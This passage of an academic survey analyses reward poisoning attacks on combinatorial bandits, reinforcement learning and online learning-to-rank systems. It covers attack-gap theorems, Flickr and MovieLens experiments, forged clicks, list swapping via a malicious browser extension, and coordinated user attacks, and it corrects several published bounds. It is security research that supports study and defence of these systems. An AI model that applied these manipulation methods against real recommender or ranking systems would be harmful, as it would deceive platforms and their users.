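In reinforcement learning with known transition probabilities, a rival policy can also collect rewards that the attacker has to leave genuine. Balasubramanian and colleagues reduce this setting to a combinatorial bandit by treating policies as super arms and state-action pairs as base arms. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's mean reward times its expected number of visits per episode. This sum is monotone and satisfies the smoothness condition with B = 1, so the theorem on the attack gap applies. (If an episode can visit a pair more than once, the expected number of visits is not a probability, but using separate base arms for each step of the episode solves this.) With 10 states and 4 actions, 40 base arms describe more than one million policies that assign one action to each state. The transition probabilities must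 be known because the oracle has to compute the best policy for any given rewards. Suppose a target policy reaches a state with a reward of 1 in 10% of episodes, a rival reaches it in 90%, and both then take the same action. If there are no other rewards, the gap is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, because the learner keeps observing the reward under the target policy and the attacker would have to keep altering it to hide it. Rangi and colleagues had earlier constructed a two-step problem that resists reward poisoning, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate a margin of −0.1 for it under their own criterion.

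### Experiments on Flickr and MovieLens

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the attack in simulations of all four problems. For coverage, spanning trees and shortest paths, they used part of the Flickr network. They kept nodes with 2 to 75 connections and then took the largest connected part, which has 1,892 nodes and 7,052 directed edges. Each edge's activation weight in the dataset served as its mean outcome. For rankings, they used film ratings from MovieLens and set the chance of a click on a film to the estimated probability that a random user would give it at least three stars. The main text describes a random sample of 5,000 out of about 9,000 films, but the appendix of the published version describes the top 1,000.

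They chose the targets as follows:

| Problem | First type of target | Second type of target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | the K nodes ranked K + 1 to 2K by average outgoing weight | K random nodes with an average outgoing weight above 0.5 |
| Spanning tree | the second-best tree | the best tree for edge costs drawn at random between 0 and 1 |
| Shortest path | a path built to be unattackable | the shortest path between two random nodes for random edge costs |
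| Ranking | items with an average click probability above 0.1 | none |

In the coverage row, K is the number of nodes the learner may choose. The coverage experiments used CUCB with a greedy oracle as the learner. The ranking experiments tested attacks on three related algorithms, CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB and CascadeUCB-V, which calculate their confidence bounds differently. The results are averages over at least ten runs of each experiment. The shortest-path experiments used 100 targets of each type, with ten repetitions per target.

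Apart from the unattackable paths, the total number of altered outcomes grew sublinearly in all four problems, while the number of target plays grew linearly. The highest labels on the axes of the plots show the scale of the results:

| Problem | Rounds | Altered outcomes | Plays of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Spanning tree | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Shortest path | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
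| Ranking | 100,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The spanning tree result is the clearest. A tree in this network has 1,891 edges, which leaves between 1,635 and 5,161 edges outside the target, depending on how many directed edges run in both directions. The attack used about 2,000 false outcomes, on the order of one per outside edge. The second-best tree is an easy target because it differs from the best one in a single edge, but the attack also succeeded with target trees chosen using random costs.

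In the coverage experiment, target plays rose steadily after about 5,000 rounds. But the axis labels for target plays stop at 20,000 in a run of 100,000 rounds, so on average the learner played something else most of the time. This fits an attack that is slowly taking effect, but it falls short of the near-total control described in the definition of attackability. Results varied more for random targets than for fixed ones. The attack altered about 20,000 outcomes, far fewer than the 9 × 10¹⁷ that the theoretical bound allows for a network of this size and a gap of one visitor.

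On the unattackable paths, by contrast, the number of altered outcomes grew linearly and the number of target plays stayed almost constant. The attacker reported a cost of 1 for every edge outside the target, but the learner kept playing other paths, so the attacker had to falsify more outcomes in every round without benefit. This test shows only that one particular attack fails. The claim that every attack altering few outcomes fails against CUCB rests on the theorem.

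Balasubramanian and colleagues built these paths by starting a random walk at a random node and stopping when the walk's cost exceeded the "shortest path length" to the current node by more than 0.5. That node became the destination. If the walk had not reached such a node after 50 steps, they started again elsewhere. They also required the shortest path to have more than one edge.

The construction guarantees a negative gap only if "length" means the number of edges. The rival with the fewest edges then cannot appear to cost more than its number of edges, which puts the gap below −0.5. If "length" means cost, some of the paths could be attackable. For example, a target with four edges costing 0.4 each has a total cost of 1.6, which is 0.6 more than a separate rival with two edges costing 0.5 each. But the attacker can make that rival appear to cost 2, so the gap is +0.4. The reported results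 fit better if "length" means the number of edges.

The random target paths were shortest paths under random edge costs, which tend to have few edges. By the gap formula, paths with few edges are easier to attack, so success with these targets does not show that most paths are attackable. Making traffic take a long detour is harder for an attacker.

### Influence maximisation

Influence maximisation, in which the spread can go beyond the seeds' neighbours, also needs an approximate oracle. Balasubramanian and colleagues have no theorem for it and tried a heuristic instead. The attacker defines a zone containing everyone less than ℓ steps from a target seed. It leaves an edge's outcome unchanged if either end is in the zone and reports all other observed edges as failures. With ℓ = 1, the zone contains only the target seeds. With ℓ = ∞, it contains everyone at a finite distance from a target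 seed, and the attacker changes nothing.

The experiments used ℓ = 1, 2 and 3 over 5,000 rounds, with at least five repetitions and IMM, a standard approximate oracle. For most of the run, the learner chose either none or 20% of the target nodes (one node if the target has five). It never played the complete target set, and the share of target nodes it chose showed no upward trend. The number of altered outcomes per round fell over time, but the axis labels for the total reach 30,000, compared with 5,000 in a coverage experiment of the same length.

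In that coverage experiment, the learner also did not play the full target set within 5,000 rounds, but the share of target nodes it chose was rising, and it played the full set in the run of 100,000 rounds. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the oracle, since the rewards in the two problems are nearly the same when ℓ = 1. They name the short run as another possible cause and do not conclude that influence maximisation is immune.

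The heuristic can also fail, regardless of the oracle or the length of the run, because it doesn't alter the feedback from edges that lead into the target. Choosing a neighbour can therefore also win the people the target influences. Suppose the learner chooses one seed. The target, Ann, wins over each of three followers with probability 0.5, so choosing her wins 2.5 people on average, including Ann herself. Bob can influence only Ann, whom he wins over with probability 0.9. Choosing Bob therefore wins 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 people on average.

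With ℓ = 1, the attacker leaves the edge from Bob to Ann alone because one end is the target. Bob still looks better than Ann, and the attack fails. But if Ann's influence cannot reach Bob, choosing her never triggers that edge, and the attacker can report it as a failure with little manipulation of the rewards. Bob then appears to win over only himself, and Ann has an attack gap of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. An exact oracle is easy to compute in a network this small, so the problem is attackable even though the heuristic fails on it.

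The heuristic has a second weakness, which Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the learner plays the target, the spread has a fixed chance of leaving the zone, and the attacker must then falsify more outcomes. The total number of falsified outcomes therefore grows linearly with T for any fixed ℓ that leaves part of the reachable network outside the zone. A larger zone makes such rounds rarer, so an attacker who knows the length of the run can choose ℓ to keep the total low, but a larger zone also leaves more of the rivals' genuine influence visible.

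In some networks, the attack gap does indicate resistance. If every node can reach every other node with positive probability, any set of seeds can trigger every edge. O(S) then contains all base arms, so the attacker has no arm it can set to 0 with little corruption. The attack gap is just the target's true reward minus the best rival's, which is negative for every target worse than the best set. With an exact oracle, all such targets would be unattackable under the theorem.

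This protection may take a very long time to appear, because it depends on the learner observing distant edges while it plays the target. In the earlier chain of edges that each succeed with probability 0.1, a spread reaches the sixth edge once in 100,000 attempts. Until the learner has seen enough genuine outcomes from such edges, an attacker can keep its estimates of them false, as in the example with a rarely triggered base arm. The Flickr network used in the experiments is connected only if the direction of its edges is ignored, so the protection may not apply there even eventually.

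*Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (Cheng, Nourani-Koliji and Maghsudi, 2024) treats influence maximisation as vulnerable. It studies users who occasionally behave unusually, which changes the probabilities with which they influence their neighbours. Such a user can distort the observed spread without being a seed, by lying on the route from a seed to other people. According to the paper, even a tiny change in these probabilities can sometimes alter the entire seed set that an ordinary learner chooses. Cheng and colleagues propose a learner whose regret bound has one term of order √T, up to logarithms, and another proportional to C, the largest total change in any one user's influence probabilities over the run. These users change the real spread, whereas a reward poisoning attacker changes only what the learner observes, so the paper does not provide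 the missing reward poisoning attack on influence maximisation. It does suggest that the failure of the heuristic attack is weak evidence that influence maximisation is safe.

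## What the attacker needs to know about the environment

The sign of the attack gap depends on the true means, which the attacker may not know. For a single fixed target this hardly matters, because the attacker can report 0 for every base arm outside the target without knowing the means. If the gap is negative, no attack that uses only a little tampering would have worked against CUCB anyway. Not knowing the means becomes a problem when the attacker would accept any of several targets and only some of them have a positive gap, because it then has to choose among them.

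In ordinary bandits, an attacker can promote almost any target arm by falsely lowering the rewards of the other arms. The attacks by Liu and Shroff and by Ma and Zhou therefore need no advance knowledge of the rewards or losses.

Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear bandits. Their attacker first spends about √T rounds making the target look best to LinUCB, to learn the target's true reward. It then judges whether the problem is attackable. This judgement can be wrong in either direction, but errors become unlikely in long runs.

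When the attacker then switches to its final false weights, the learner's records still contain about √T false rewards for the target. The attacker cancels them by changing a single reward the next time LinUCB plays the target. In a run of a million rounds with 1,000 early plays, each reported 0.2 too high, that reward would have to be about 200 too low. If rewards were limited to between 0 and 1, the attacker would have to spread the correction over at least 200 plays.

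In a linear bandit, the attacker reverses its own false reports once, at an attack cost of order √T. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a combinatorial problem in which the attacker may have to reverse its reports many times, each time at several times the previous attack cost. By their Theorem 4.1, this problem is polynomially attackable if the attacker knows the arms' means, but no attack can efficiently defeat CUCB on it without that knowledge.

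### One good target among many

The problem has n pairs of base arms, (a₁, b₁) to (aₙ, bₙ). For a small number ε, every b has mean 1 − ε, one of the a's has mean 1, and the other a's have mean 1 − 2ε. The attacker does not know which a has mean 1.

There are n candidate target super arms, and the attacker accepts any of them. Candidate j triggers base arms aⱼ and bⱼ, and its reward is the sum of their outcomes. Two other super arms compete with the candidates. The pooled super arm triggers b₁, …, bₙ, and its reward is the sum of their outcomes plus 1 − ε. The fallback super arm triggers no base arms and always gives a reward of 2 − 2ε.

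| Super arm | Triggers | Expected reward | With ε = 0.1, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | its own a and b | 2 − ε | 1.9 |
| Any other candidate | its own a and b | 2 − 3ε | 1.7 |
| Pooled | every b | (n + 1)(1 − ε) | 9.9 |
| Fallback | nothing | 2 − 2ε | 1.8 |

A candidate's attack gap is calculated with every base arm outside it set to 0. The other candidates then have a reward of 0. The pooled super arm keeps one b and its fixed reward, for a total of 2 − 2ε, the same as the fallback. The good candidate therefore has a gap of (2 − ε) − (2 − 2ε) = ε, and every other candidate has a gap of (2 − 3ε) − (2 − 2ε) = −ε.

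An attacker who knows the means picks the good candidate and reports 0 for the other nine pairs. The pooled super arm looks worse than the target once the optimistic values of the nine other b's add up to less than 0.1. With CUCB's radius, that takes about 12,150 ln T plays of the pooled super arm, or about 196,000 over 10 million rounds, so the learner spends 98% of the run on the target. If outcomes are always 0 or 1, the attacker alters about 1.6 million of them. That is a large number, but it grows only with ln T.

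### Why testing candidates takes so long

An attacker who doesn't know the means can test whether a candidate is good only by getting the learner to play it, because no other super arm triggers its base arm a. A few plays are enough, since an a with mean 1 always produces a 1 and a single lower outcome rules the candidate out. The difficulty is getting the learner to move from one candidate to the next.

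CUCB plays candidate j only if it looks at least as good as both competitors. With ε = 0.1, this gives two conditions:

- The optimistic values of aⱼ and bⱼ add up to at least 1.8, or the learner would prefer the fallback. Neither value can exceed 1, so bⱼ must look like at least 0.8.
- The optimistic values of the other nine b's add up to at most 0.1, or the learner would prefer the pooled super arm.

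While the learner plays candidate 1, b₂ therefore appears to be at most 0.1. It must appear to be at least 0.8 before the learner will play candidate 2, so only the pooled super arm can supply the outcomes that raise it.

Suppose the learner has x observations of b₂ when it leaves candidate 1. Their average is at most ε, and so is the confidence radius. To reach an optimistic value of 1 − 2ε, the average has to rise to at least 1 − 3ε. If the attacker reports a 1 in each of x′ further observations, this requires

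(εx + x′) / (x + x′) ≥ 1 − 3ε, or x′ ≥ x(1 − 4ε) / (3ε).

For ε = 0.1, x′ is at least 2x, so the total number of observations at least triples. Playing the pooled super arm also at least triples the observations of b₃, b₄ and the rest, and the attacker has to keep all of these arms looking worthless while it promotes b₂. To move on to candidate 3, it must then overturn at least three times as many false reports as before.

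Balasubramanian and colleagues print a larger factor, 1/(2ε), which is 5 here, because the last step of their algebra drops a 3 from the denominator. They also start the count at a single observation. In fact the learner needs about 144,000 plays of the pooled super arm before it tries even the first candidate, since nine confidence radii have to add up to no more than 0.1. The two corrections pull in opposite directions, and the corrected bound is the higher one:

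| Candidates visited | Minimum rounds, as printed | Minimum rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 144,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 432,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 3.9 million |
| 5 | 625 | 11.7 million |
| 10 | 1.95 million | 2.8 billion |

The proof also assumes that the confidence radius of an unobserved arm never grows, whereas in CUCB it grows with ln t. This makes no difference here, because the radii start at about 0.01 and would grow by only about a third over 2.8 billion rounds.

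The proof then makes each candidate equally likely to be the good one and considers a run in which the learner can visit at most half of them. The length of such a run is exponential in n, so it exceeds any polynomial threshold for large enough n. With probability at least 1/2, the learner never plays the good candidate. In that case, every candidate it plays has a negative gap, so CUCB abandons each after a sublinear number of plays unless the attacker alters too many outcomes. In the example, an attacker that does not know the means can try at most four of the ten candidates in 10 million rounds. Its chance of success is at most 40%, whereas an informed attacker would control 98% of the rounds in the same run.

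### How far the result reaches

The theorem rules out a single attack that works wherever the good candidate is, but it does not make any one version of the problem safe. An attacker who always targets the first pair needs no knowledge of the environment and succeeds whenever that pair is the good one. Balasubramanian and colleagues write in their conclusion that the example is "polynomially unattackable" when the means are unknown, but by their own definition an unattackable problem resists every attack, including one that targets the right pair by luck.

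One suggested heuristic is to pick a target at random from the acceptable ones and run the usual attack on it. The attack succeeds if that target has a positive gap. On the hard problem, the chance of this is 1/n with n candidates, or 10% with ten. If half of the acceptable targets have a positive gap, the chance is 50%. An attacker with partial knowledge can raise it further by ruling out some of the targets without a positive gap.

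The difficulty of the problem also depends on the fallback. Removing it would leave every gap unchanged, because the pooled super arm also appears to give a reward of 2 − 2ε, but the attacker could then simply report every b as 0. An a that the learner has never observed has an optimistic value of 1, so every untried candidate would appear to give a reward of at least 1, while the apparent reward of the pooled super arm would fall towards 0.9. The learner would then try the candidates on its own, playing each a few dozen times. The fallback prevents this because it always gives a reward of 1.8 and produces no outcomes that the attacker could falsify.

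Finally, the theorem covers only CUCB. The amount of poisoning needed for a reversal grows so quickly because CUCB weights all past outcomes equally, so old false reports are never discounted.

### Are attacks difficult in practice?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits are "difficult in practice" because the environment is usually unknown, and that no general attack strategy exists. The theorem implies that there is no general strategy, if that means one that succeeds against CUCB on every problem an informed attacker could attack. But it doesn't imply that attacks are difficult in practice, and most of their other results are evidence against that claim.

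In spanning tree, ranking and coverage problems, almost every target has a positive gap whatever the means are. An attacker can therefore choose a target without knowing the means and run the attack, so the paper describes these problems as mostly attackable in unknown environments. Rankings and advertising are among the applications that motivate research on combinatorial bandits, whereas the hard problem corresponds to no application.

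Not knowing the environment can still hurt the attacker in these problems, because the chosen target may have a positive but tiny gap. For spanning trees, each outside edge is observed at most about 2,400 times over 10 million rounds if the gap is 0.1, and at most about 242,000 times if it is 0.01. With a gap of 0.001, the limit exceeds the length of the run, so the attack might not take effect in time. An attacker who knew the edge costs would avoid a tree containing an edge that nearly always costs the maximum.

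Shortest paths are the unsettled case because the gap can have either sign. The attacker can make some progress by looking for an acceptable path with the fewest edges, which requires a map of the network but no costs. In the Flickr experiments, the attack also succeeded with target paths chosen at random, without using the true costs. If every acceptable path has more edges than some rival path, the sign depends on costs that the attacker would have to learn from the edges the learner tries. It is an open question whether a road or computer network could prevent that learning, as the hard problem does.

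The evidence suggests that an attacker's lack of knowledge about the environment can protect a combinatorial learner when there are many acceptable targets, few of them are vulnerable, and testing one disrupts the conditions for testing the next. It gives little protection when most targets are vulnerable.

### Attackers who learn the environment

Research on reinforcement learning has gone further in studying attackers who don't know the environment at the start, though some of these attackers have extra powers. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. If rewards can take any value, this attacker can steer any learner whose regret is of order √T to a chosen policy by changing only the rewards. The total change is also of order √T,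 up to logarithmic factors. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards fails in some problems, even if the attacker knows the environment.

An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions succeeds without knowing the environment or having to estimate it. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target policy's action and reports a reward of 0. This works because every choice then leads to the same next states, and only the target policy's action earns a reward. The number of replaced actions and the total change to the rewards are each of order √T.

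An attacker who could replace the learner's super arm could also overcome the hard combinatorial problem by playing each of the ten candidates 20 times, which would take 200 rounds. If outcomes are always 0 or 1, an arm with mean 0.8 has only about a 1% chance of producing 20 ones in a row.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who does not know its best target. The attacker receives its own reward, first explores to find a policy that nearly maximizes that reward, and then forces the learners towards that policy. The manipulation in both phases counts towards the total, so the approach is worthwhile only if exploring requires little of it. In the hard problem, an attacker limited to false outcomes cannot explore with little manipulation.

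Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage method for attacking linear Markov decision processes when the attacker can only falsify rewards. It resembles the method for linear bandits. The attacker first makes the target policy look best for about √T episodes and uses the true rewards it sees to estimate the policy's value. It then computes penalties for all other actions. The total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, but this guarantee holds only if the learner is of a particular optimistic type, the permitted actions never lead out of a known set of states, and a suitable schedule exists for correcting the early false rewards. If the method finds no workable penalties, the problem may still be attackable another way.

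This guarantee covers one target policy. For a set of policies that reach different states, even an attacker who knows the environment has to check each policy separately, but can do so by calculation before the run begins. An attacker who doesn't know the environment would have to test the policies through the learner, which becomes exponentially harder in the combinatorial example.

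## Forged clicks in ranked lists

Almost any set of items in a ranking is a possible target under the attack-gap condition, which assumes that the attacker can report any outcome for each item the user saw. But rankers learn from clicks, and some click patterns cannot occur. How much this restricts an attacker depends on the click model, the rule for how users read and click on a list.

In the position-based model, a user reads position k with a fixed probability κₖ, whatever else is on the list, and may click several items, so erasing a click changes the record of only that item. In the cascade model, the user stops at the first click, so erasing it also changes the records of later items. If the attacker erases a click on the third of ten items, the learner records all ten as read and rejected. The seven unread items each receive a false outcome of 0, including any that the attacker wants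 to promote.

### Moving a click down the list

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks for both models. The attacker intercepts the clicks as in the standard threat model, but the clicks it reports must be possible under the click model. In the cascade model, it can therefore report at most one click per round. The attack cost is the number of clicks added or erased. The attacker wants a target item to appear in any position on the list in all but a sublinear number of rounds.

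The learner must also fill the other K − 1 places in the list, so an attacker who erased the clicks on every item except the target would have to keep doing so forever. In Zuo and colleagues' attack, the attacker instead picks K − 1 other items at random and protects them along with the target. The attacker erases clicks on the remaining items just often enough to keep each one's reported average at least Δ₀ below a cautious estimate for every protected item.

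Clicks are either 0 or 1, but the earlier attack by Jun and colleagues on ordinary bandits can require lowering an outcome by amounts such as 0.4 or 1.3. Zuo and colleagues round 0.4 up to a whole click. Because a reduction of 1.3 is impossible, they have the attacker use the last estimate it managed to stay below instead. They prove by induction that a valid change then always exists.

The paper's position-based learner, PBM-UCB, knows the reading probabilities. Under attack, it shows each outside item at most about (1 + ε) ln T / (2κ_K²Δ₀²) times in T rounds, where ε is a small parameter of the learner. For lists of 10 from 50 items, with κ_K = 0.5 and Δ₀ = ε = 0.1, the limits for the 40 outside items add up to more than 100,000 in a run of 100,000 rounds, so they guarantee nothing. In a run of 10 million rounds, they add up to 1.4% of the rounds.

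Against CascadeUCB1, the UCB learner for the cascade model, the attacker replaces each erased click with a click on the first protected item further down the list. Suppose the user sees the list X, Y, P, Z, where only P is protected, and clicks X. The attacker reports a click on P instead, so the learner records 0 for X and Y, 1 for P and nothing for Z, all of which helps the attacker. If no protected item appears below X, the attacker reports no click, and the learner records false zeros only for unprotected items.

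Over T rounds, the learner observes each outside item at most 1 + 3 ln T / Δ₀² times, where Δ₀ is the margin. If an outside item has a click probability of 0.5, the target has 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, this limit is about 3,450 observations in 100,000 rounds. Once the attacker's estimates are accurate, it erases a click in roughly 40% of them, or about 1,380 clicks. The paper's cost bound leaves out the replacement clicks, which can double the total.

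### Items that nobody reads

An outside item near the bottom of the list may appear hundreds of times for each time a user reads it, so a limit on observations does not limit its appearances. Zuo and colleagues instead use regret to bound the number of appearances. Given the false clicks, lists containing a particular outside item add at most 12 ln T / Δ₀ to CascadeUCB1's apparent regret. If each such list adds at least qΔ₀, the item can appear on at most 12 ln T / (qΔ₀²) lists.

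The paper sets q to the product of the click probabilities of the K − 1 most attractive items (and calls it p*, which has another meaning here). This looks like a mistake, because swapping one item for another matters only if no other item on the list attracts the user, so q should be the product of the probabilities of *not* clicking. For nine items with click probabilities of 0.1, the printed formula gives one in a billion and the corrected one gives 0.39. If the click probabilities are 0.9, the two values are reversed, and the printed bound implies a far faster attack than the argument supports.

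The experiments ran for 100,000 rounds on synthetic data and on film ratings from MovieLens. The paper reports costs relative to a cruder attack, which erases every click outside the protected set whenever it can:

| Click model | Data | Items | List length | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | synthetic | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Position-based | MovieLens | 100 | 10 | 40% |
| Cascade | synthetic | 16 | 8 | about 30% |
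| Cascade | MovieLens | 100 | 10 | more than 50% |

The two attacks got the target onto the list about equally often. Suppressing every item except the target failed under both click models, even though it required much more tampering with clicks.

Zuo and colleagues also propose an attack for any click model and any learner with logarithmic regret. The attack erases each click on an outside item with a probability high enough that the item looks worse than the protected ones. If the item's click probability is 0.8 and the target's is 0.2, the attacker has to erase at least three quarters of the clicks. In the position-based model, the remaining clicks look like those of a genuinely unattractive item. In the cascade model, however, the attack doesn't replace the erased clicks, so protected items further down still receive false zeros. The proof shows only that the reported clicks are possible,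 but the learner's regret guarantee also requires them to follow the probabilities of some real cascade problem.

### Is the zeroing attack a valid forgery?

The general attack by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which reports 0 for every observed item outside the target, has the same difficulty. Their attacker may change outcomes only for items the user actually read. Which items those are depends on the true clicks, but the learner infers them from the reported clicks.

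Suppose the feedback also includes where the user stopped reading. If the attacker erases a click on the third item, the record shows a user who stopped there without clicking anything. This never happens in the cascade model, so a learner that checked for it could detect the attack at the first erased click. The record would be plausible only if users sometimes left early without clicking and the learner could observe where they stopped.

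If the learner sees only clicks, the forged feedback in any single round could have occurred naturally, but its average over many rounds is wrong. Suppose each list holds two items, the protected items A and B each have a click probability of 0.5, and an outside item X has a click probability of 0.8. When the learner places X above A, users click X in 80% of rounds, and the attacker erases all of those clicks.

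| What the attacker reports for A after erasing a click on X | A's average in these rounds |
|---|---|
| no click | 0.1 |
| always a click | 0.9 |
| a click with probability 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no replacement click, A seems to have a mean of 0.1 when ranked below X and 0.5 when ranked above it. This cannot happen in a cascade problem with fixed click probabilities, so the proof that the attack defeats every no-regret learner does not apply. The attack still works against CUCB in this example. A protected item's mean never appears lower than about 0.1, so CUCB uses X only while X's confidence radius is at least 0.1. That allows about 150 ln T observations of X, compared with 6 ln T if A and B always kept their true mean.

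The last row of the table suggests a fix. After erasing a click, the attacker continues down the list in the user's place. It reports no click for outside items, randomly generates a click for each protected item with that item's true click probability, and stops at the first click. The reports then have exactly the distribution of a cascade problem in which every outside item has mean 0, so the regret argument works again. The attacker changes at most two clicks per attacked round. However, it must know or estimate the protected items' click probabilities and invent outcomes for items the user did not read, which the original threat model does not allow.

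So the zeroing attack as stated is not a valid forgery for cascade rankings, but these rankings can still be attacked if the attacker has this extra power. Balasubramanian and colleagues successfully attacked three cascade learners in simulation, though they do not specify whether the learners saw the true stopping point.

### Changing the list instead of the clicks

Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, avoid the problem by letting real users produce the false feedback. Their attack aims to put the target item in first place and allows any click model in which the chance of a click depends only on the list, the item and its position. Both 2023 papers describe themselves as the first study of attacks on online ranking, but Bamrara's University of Virginia thesis, *Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning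 to Rank*, had already examined attacks on a ranker that learns by gradient steps.

The attacker adds 2K − 1 items to the catalogue, all less attractive than any real item. The K − 1 best of these serve as companions for the target, and the other K serve as replacements. Whenever the learner's list contains an item other than the target or a companion, the attacker shows the user a replacement in that position. The learner credits the user's clicks on the altered list to the original one, so the target and its companions appear to be the best list.

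Because real users read and click the altered lists, the attacker doesn't need to model their behaviour. But it must control what they see, which Wang and colleagues suggest it could do with, for example, a malicious browser extension. Such an extension would reach only the users who installed it, whereas the theorem assumes that the attacker can alter every list.

The attack works on any no-regret ranker, which the paper defines as one that shows the unique best list in all but a sublinear number of rounds. Cascade learners don't necessarily do this because every order of the same items gives the same reward, so the paper proves the result for CascadeUCB1 separately. The attack cost, which is the number of replaced items, is at most K times the regret divided by the smallest loss from including an outside item.

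That loss can be very small. For K = 5, suppose the target has a click probability of 0.3, the companions have 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and the best replacement has 0.01. Swapping the worst companion for the best replacement lowers the chance of a click by only 0.006, so the cost bound is about 800 times the regret. (The paper's formula uses the best companion instead of the worst, which makes the bound about four times too low here.)

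### Rankers that do not change their minds

Wang and colleagues also attack clicks directly, but only for BatchRank and TopRank. BatchRank sorts items into batches and splits a batch once there is enough evidence that some items are better than the rest. TopRank records which items have outperformed which others and ranks them in blocks accordingly. Neither algorithm reverses these decisions, so the attacker only has to corrupt the evidence they are based on.

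For a limited number of rounds, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it is on the list and no click on any other item. These reports are also valid in the cascade model, since they resemble clicks from users who like only the target. BatchRank puts the target alone in the top batch and keeps it there after the attack stops.

For BatchRank, 16m ln T attacked rounds are enough, where m is the number of items and T is the number of rounds in the run. That is about 9,200 attacked rounds for 50 items and a run of 100,000 rounds. For TopRank, the paper's formula grows with the square of m/K when the list length K is small, although the paper describes it as growing with m/K. With lists of 5 and the same run length, the formula gives about 3,500 attacked rounds for 50 items and 265,000 for 500 items, which is more rounds than the run contains.

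The experiments used lists of 5 items chosen from 50, with ten runs each on synthetic and MovieLens data. Swapping items worked against CascadeUCB1, CascadeKL-UCB, PBM-UCB, BatchRank and TopRank. In the position-based model with synthetic data, swapping succeeded against TopRank within about 500 rounds but took about 60,000 against BatchRank. Falsifying early clicks worked faster against both, and the target item was in first place almost throughout.

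Two simpler attacks, which either erased all other clicks or added clicks on the target for the first 2,000 rounds, failed against the three UCB learners. These learners keep exploring, so genuine clicks can correct their early estimates.

### Attacks by groups of users

Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, found a way to attack UCB rankers early and then stop. Their attackers are ordinary users who cannot see anyone else's clicks and want up to K items on the list. They choose a threshold w below 1/K and below the click probability of every item on their intended list, and then proceed in three phases:

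1. They click nothing until every item's optimistic value is below w, even with the exploration bonus calculated for the final round T.
2. They click the intended items, one after another, until the average of each is above w.
3. They stop, and genuine users take over.

The other items' optimistic values can never rise back above w, because the learner no longer shows those items and the attackers have already allowed for the growth of the bonus. Genuine clicks keep the intended items above w. The learner therefore never corrects its mistake. The same attack would not work if the learner occasionally showed random items.

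The first two phases take on the order of ln T rounds. In an experiment with lists of 3 from 10 films, they took a little over 2% of 500,000 rounds:

| Attack | Manipulations, CascadeUCB1 | Regret | Manipulations, PBM-UCB | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 | 0 | 2,507 |
| Early clicks on targets only | 11,265 | 15,090 | 12,811 | 21,530 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 2,927 | 145,700 | 3,432 | 198,900 |
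| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 11,265 | 147,300 | 12,811 | 192,200 |

The attack by Zuo and colleagues does about the same damage with a quarter of the manipulations, but it has to watch every round.

The term "ordinary users" understates what the attack requires, since the theorem needs the group to supply *all* the feedback in the first 11,265 rounds. Genuine clicks during this first phase would spoil it. The length of the phase also grows with 1/w². The least popular film here had a click probability of 0.082, which allowed w = 0.08. If w had to be 0.01, the first phase alone would take about 656,000 rounds, longer than the whole run.

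Attacks on rankers that many devices train together aim instead to make the ranking worse for everyone. In *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), malicious participants simulate users who are most likely to click the least relevant documents. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests the same reversed clicks alongside false model updates and an attack optimised against the paper's own defence. Reversed clicks are easy to make valid because the simulated user reads the list in the normal way and differs only in preferring less relevant documents.

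### One item, a set or an exact list

An attacker who only needs the target item somewhere on the list should protect companions more attractive than the target, so that outside items only have to look worse than the target. Getting the target to the top calls for the opposite choice. Zuo and colleagues choose companions at random, which can require the attacker to alter more clicks if one of them is very unattractive.

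The target can hold first place only if its companions are less attractive than it is. UCB rankers sort items by optimistic estimates of their value and keep receiving genuine clicks on the companions, so a more attractive companion eventually moves above the target. If the target is the least attractive item in the catalogue, no suitable companions exist, so the list-swapping attack has to plant its own. Attacks on BatchRank and TopRank avoid this problem because those learners have already fixed the target's position.

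If the attacker targets a set of K items, there are no other items to choose for the list, but the attack is otherwise the same. The position-based attack by Zuo and colleagues already allows up to K targets. One unattractive item in the set can force the attacker to falsify many clicks, because every item outside the set must look worse than it.

Forcing an exact order is harder than getting the target items into the list. Suppose users always read the first position and read the second position half the time, and the two target items have click probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Putting the better item first earns 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 clicks per round, and the reverse order earns 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. An attacker who wants the reverse order faces a gap of −0.1, because both lists contain the same items and the learner observes genuine clicks on both items. In the cascade model, the two orders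 earn the same, so the gap is 0 and the general condition does not determine whether the attack can succeed.

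## Corruption fixed before the choice and attacks made after it

In ordinary bandits, Liu and Shroff's attack takes over any learner with regret of order ln T by changing the rewards by a total of the same order. Other papers construct learners that lose only about C more than usual when someone changes the rewards by a total of C, so a small attack should do little damage to them. These results are compatible because some of the robust learners face a weaker attacker, whose changes count towards C even for arms the learner did not play. The other robust learners explore far more than usual, so taking them over requires larger changes to the rewards, but they also earn less reward even when nobody attacks.

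### Two ways to count the same attack

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced what is now called the corruption model. Each round has four steps:

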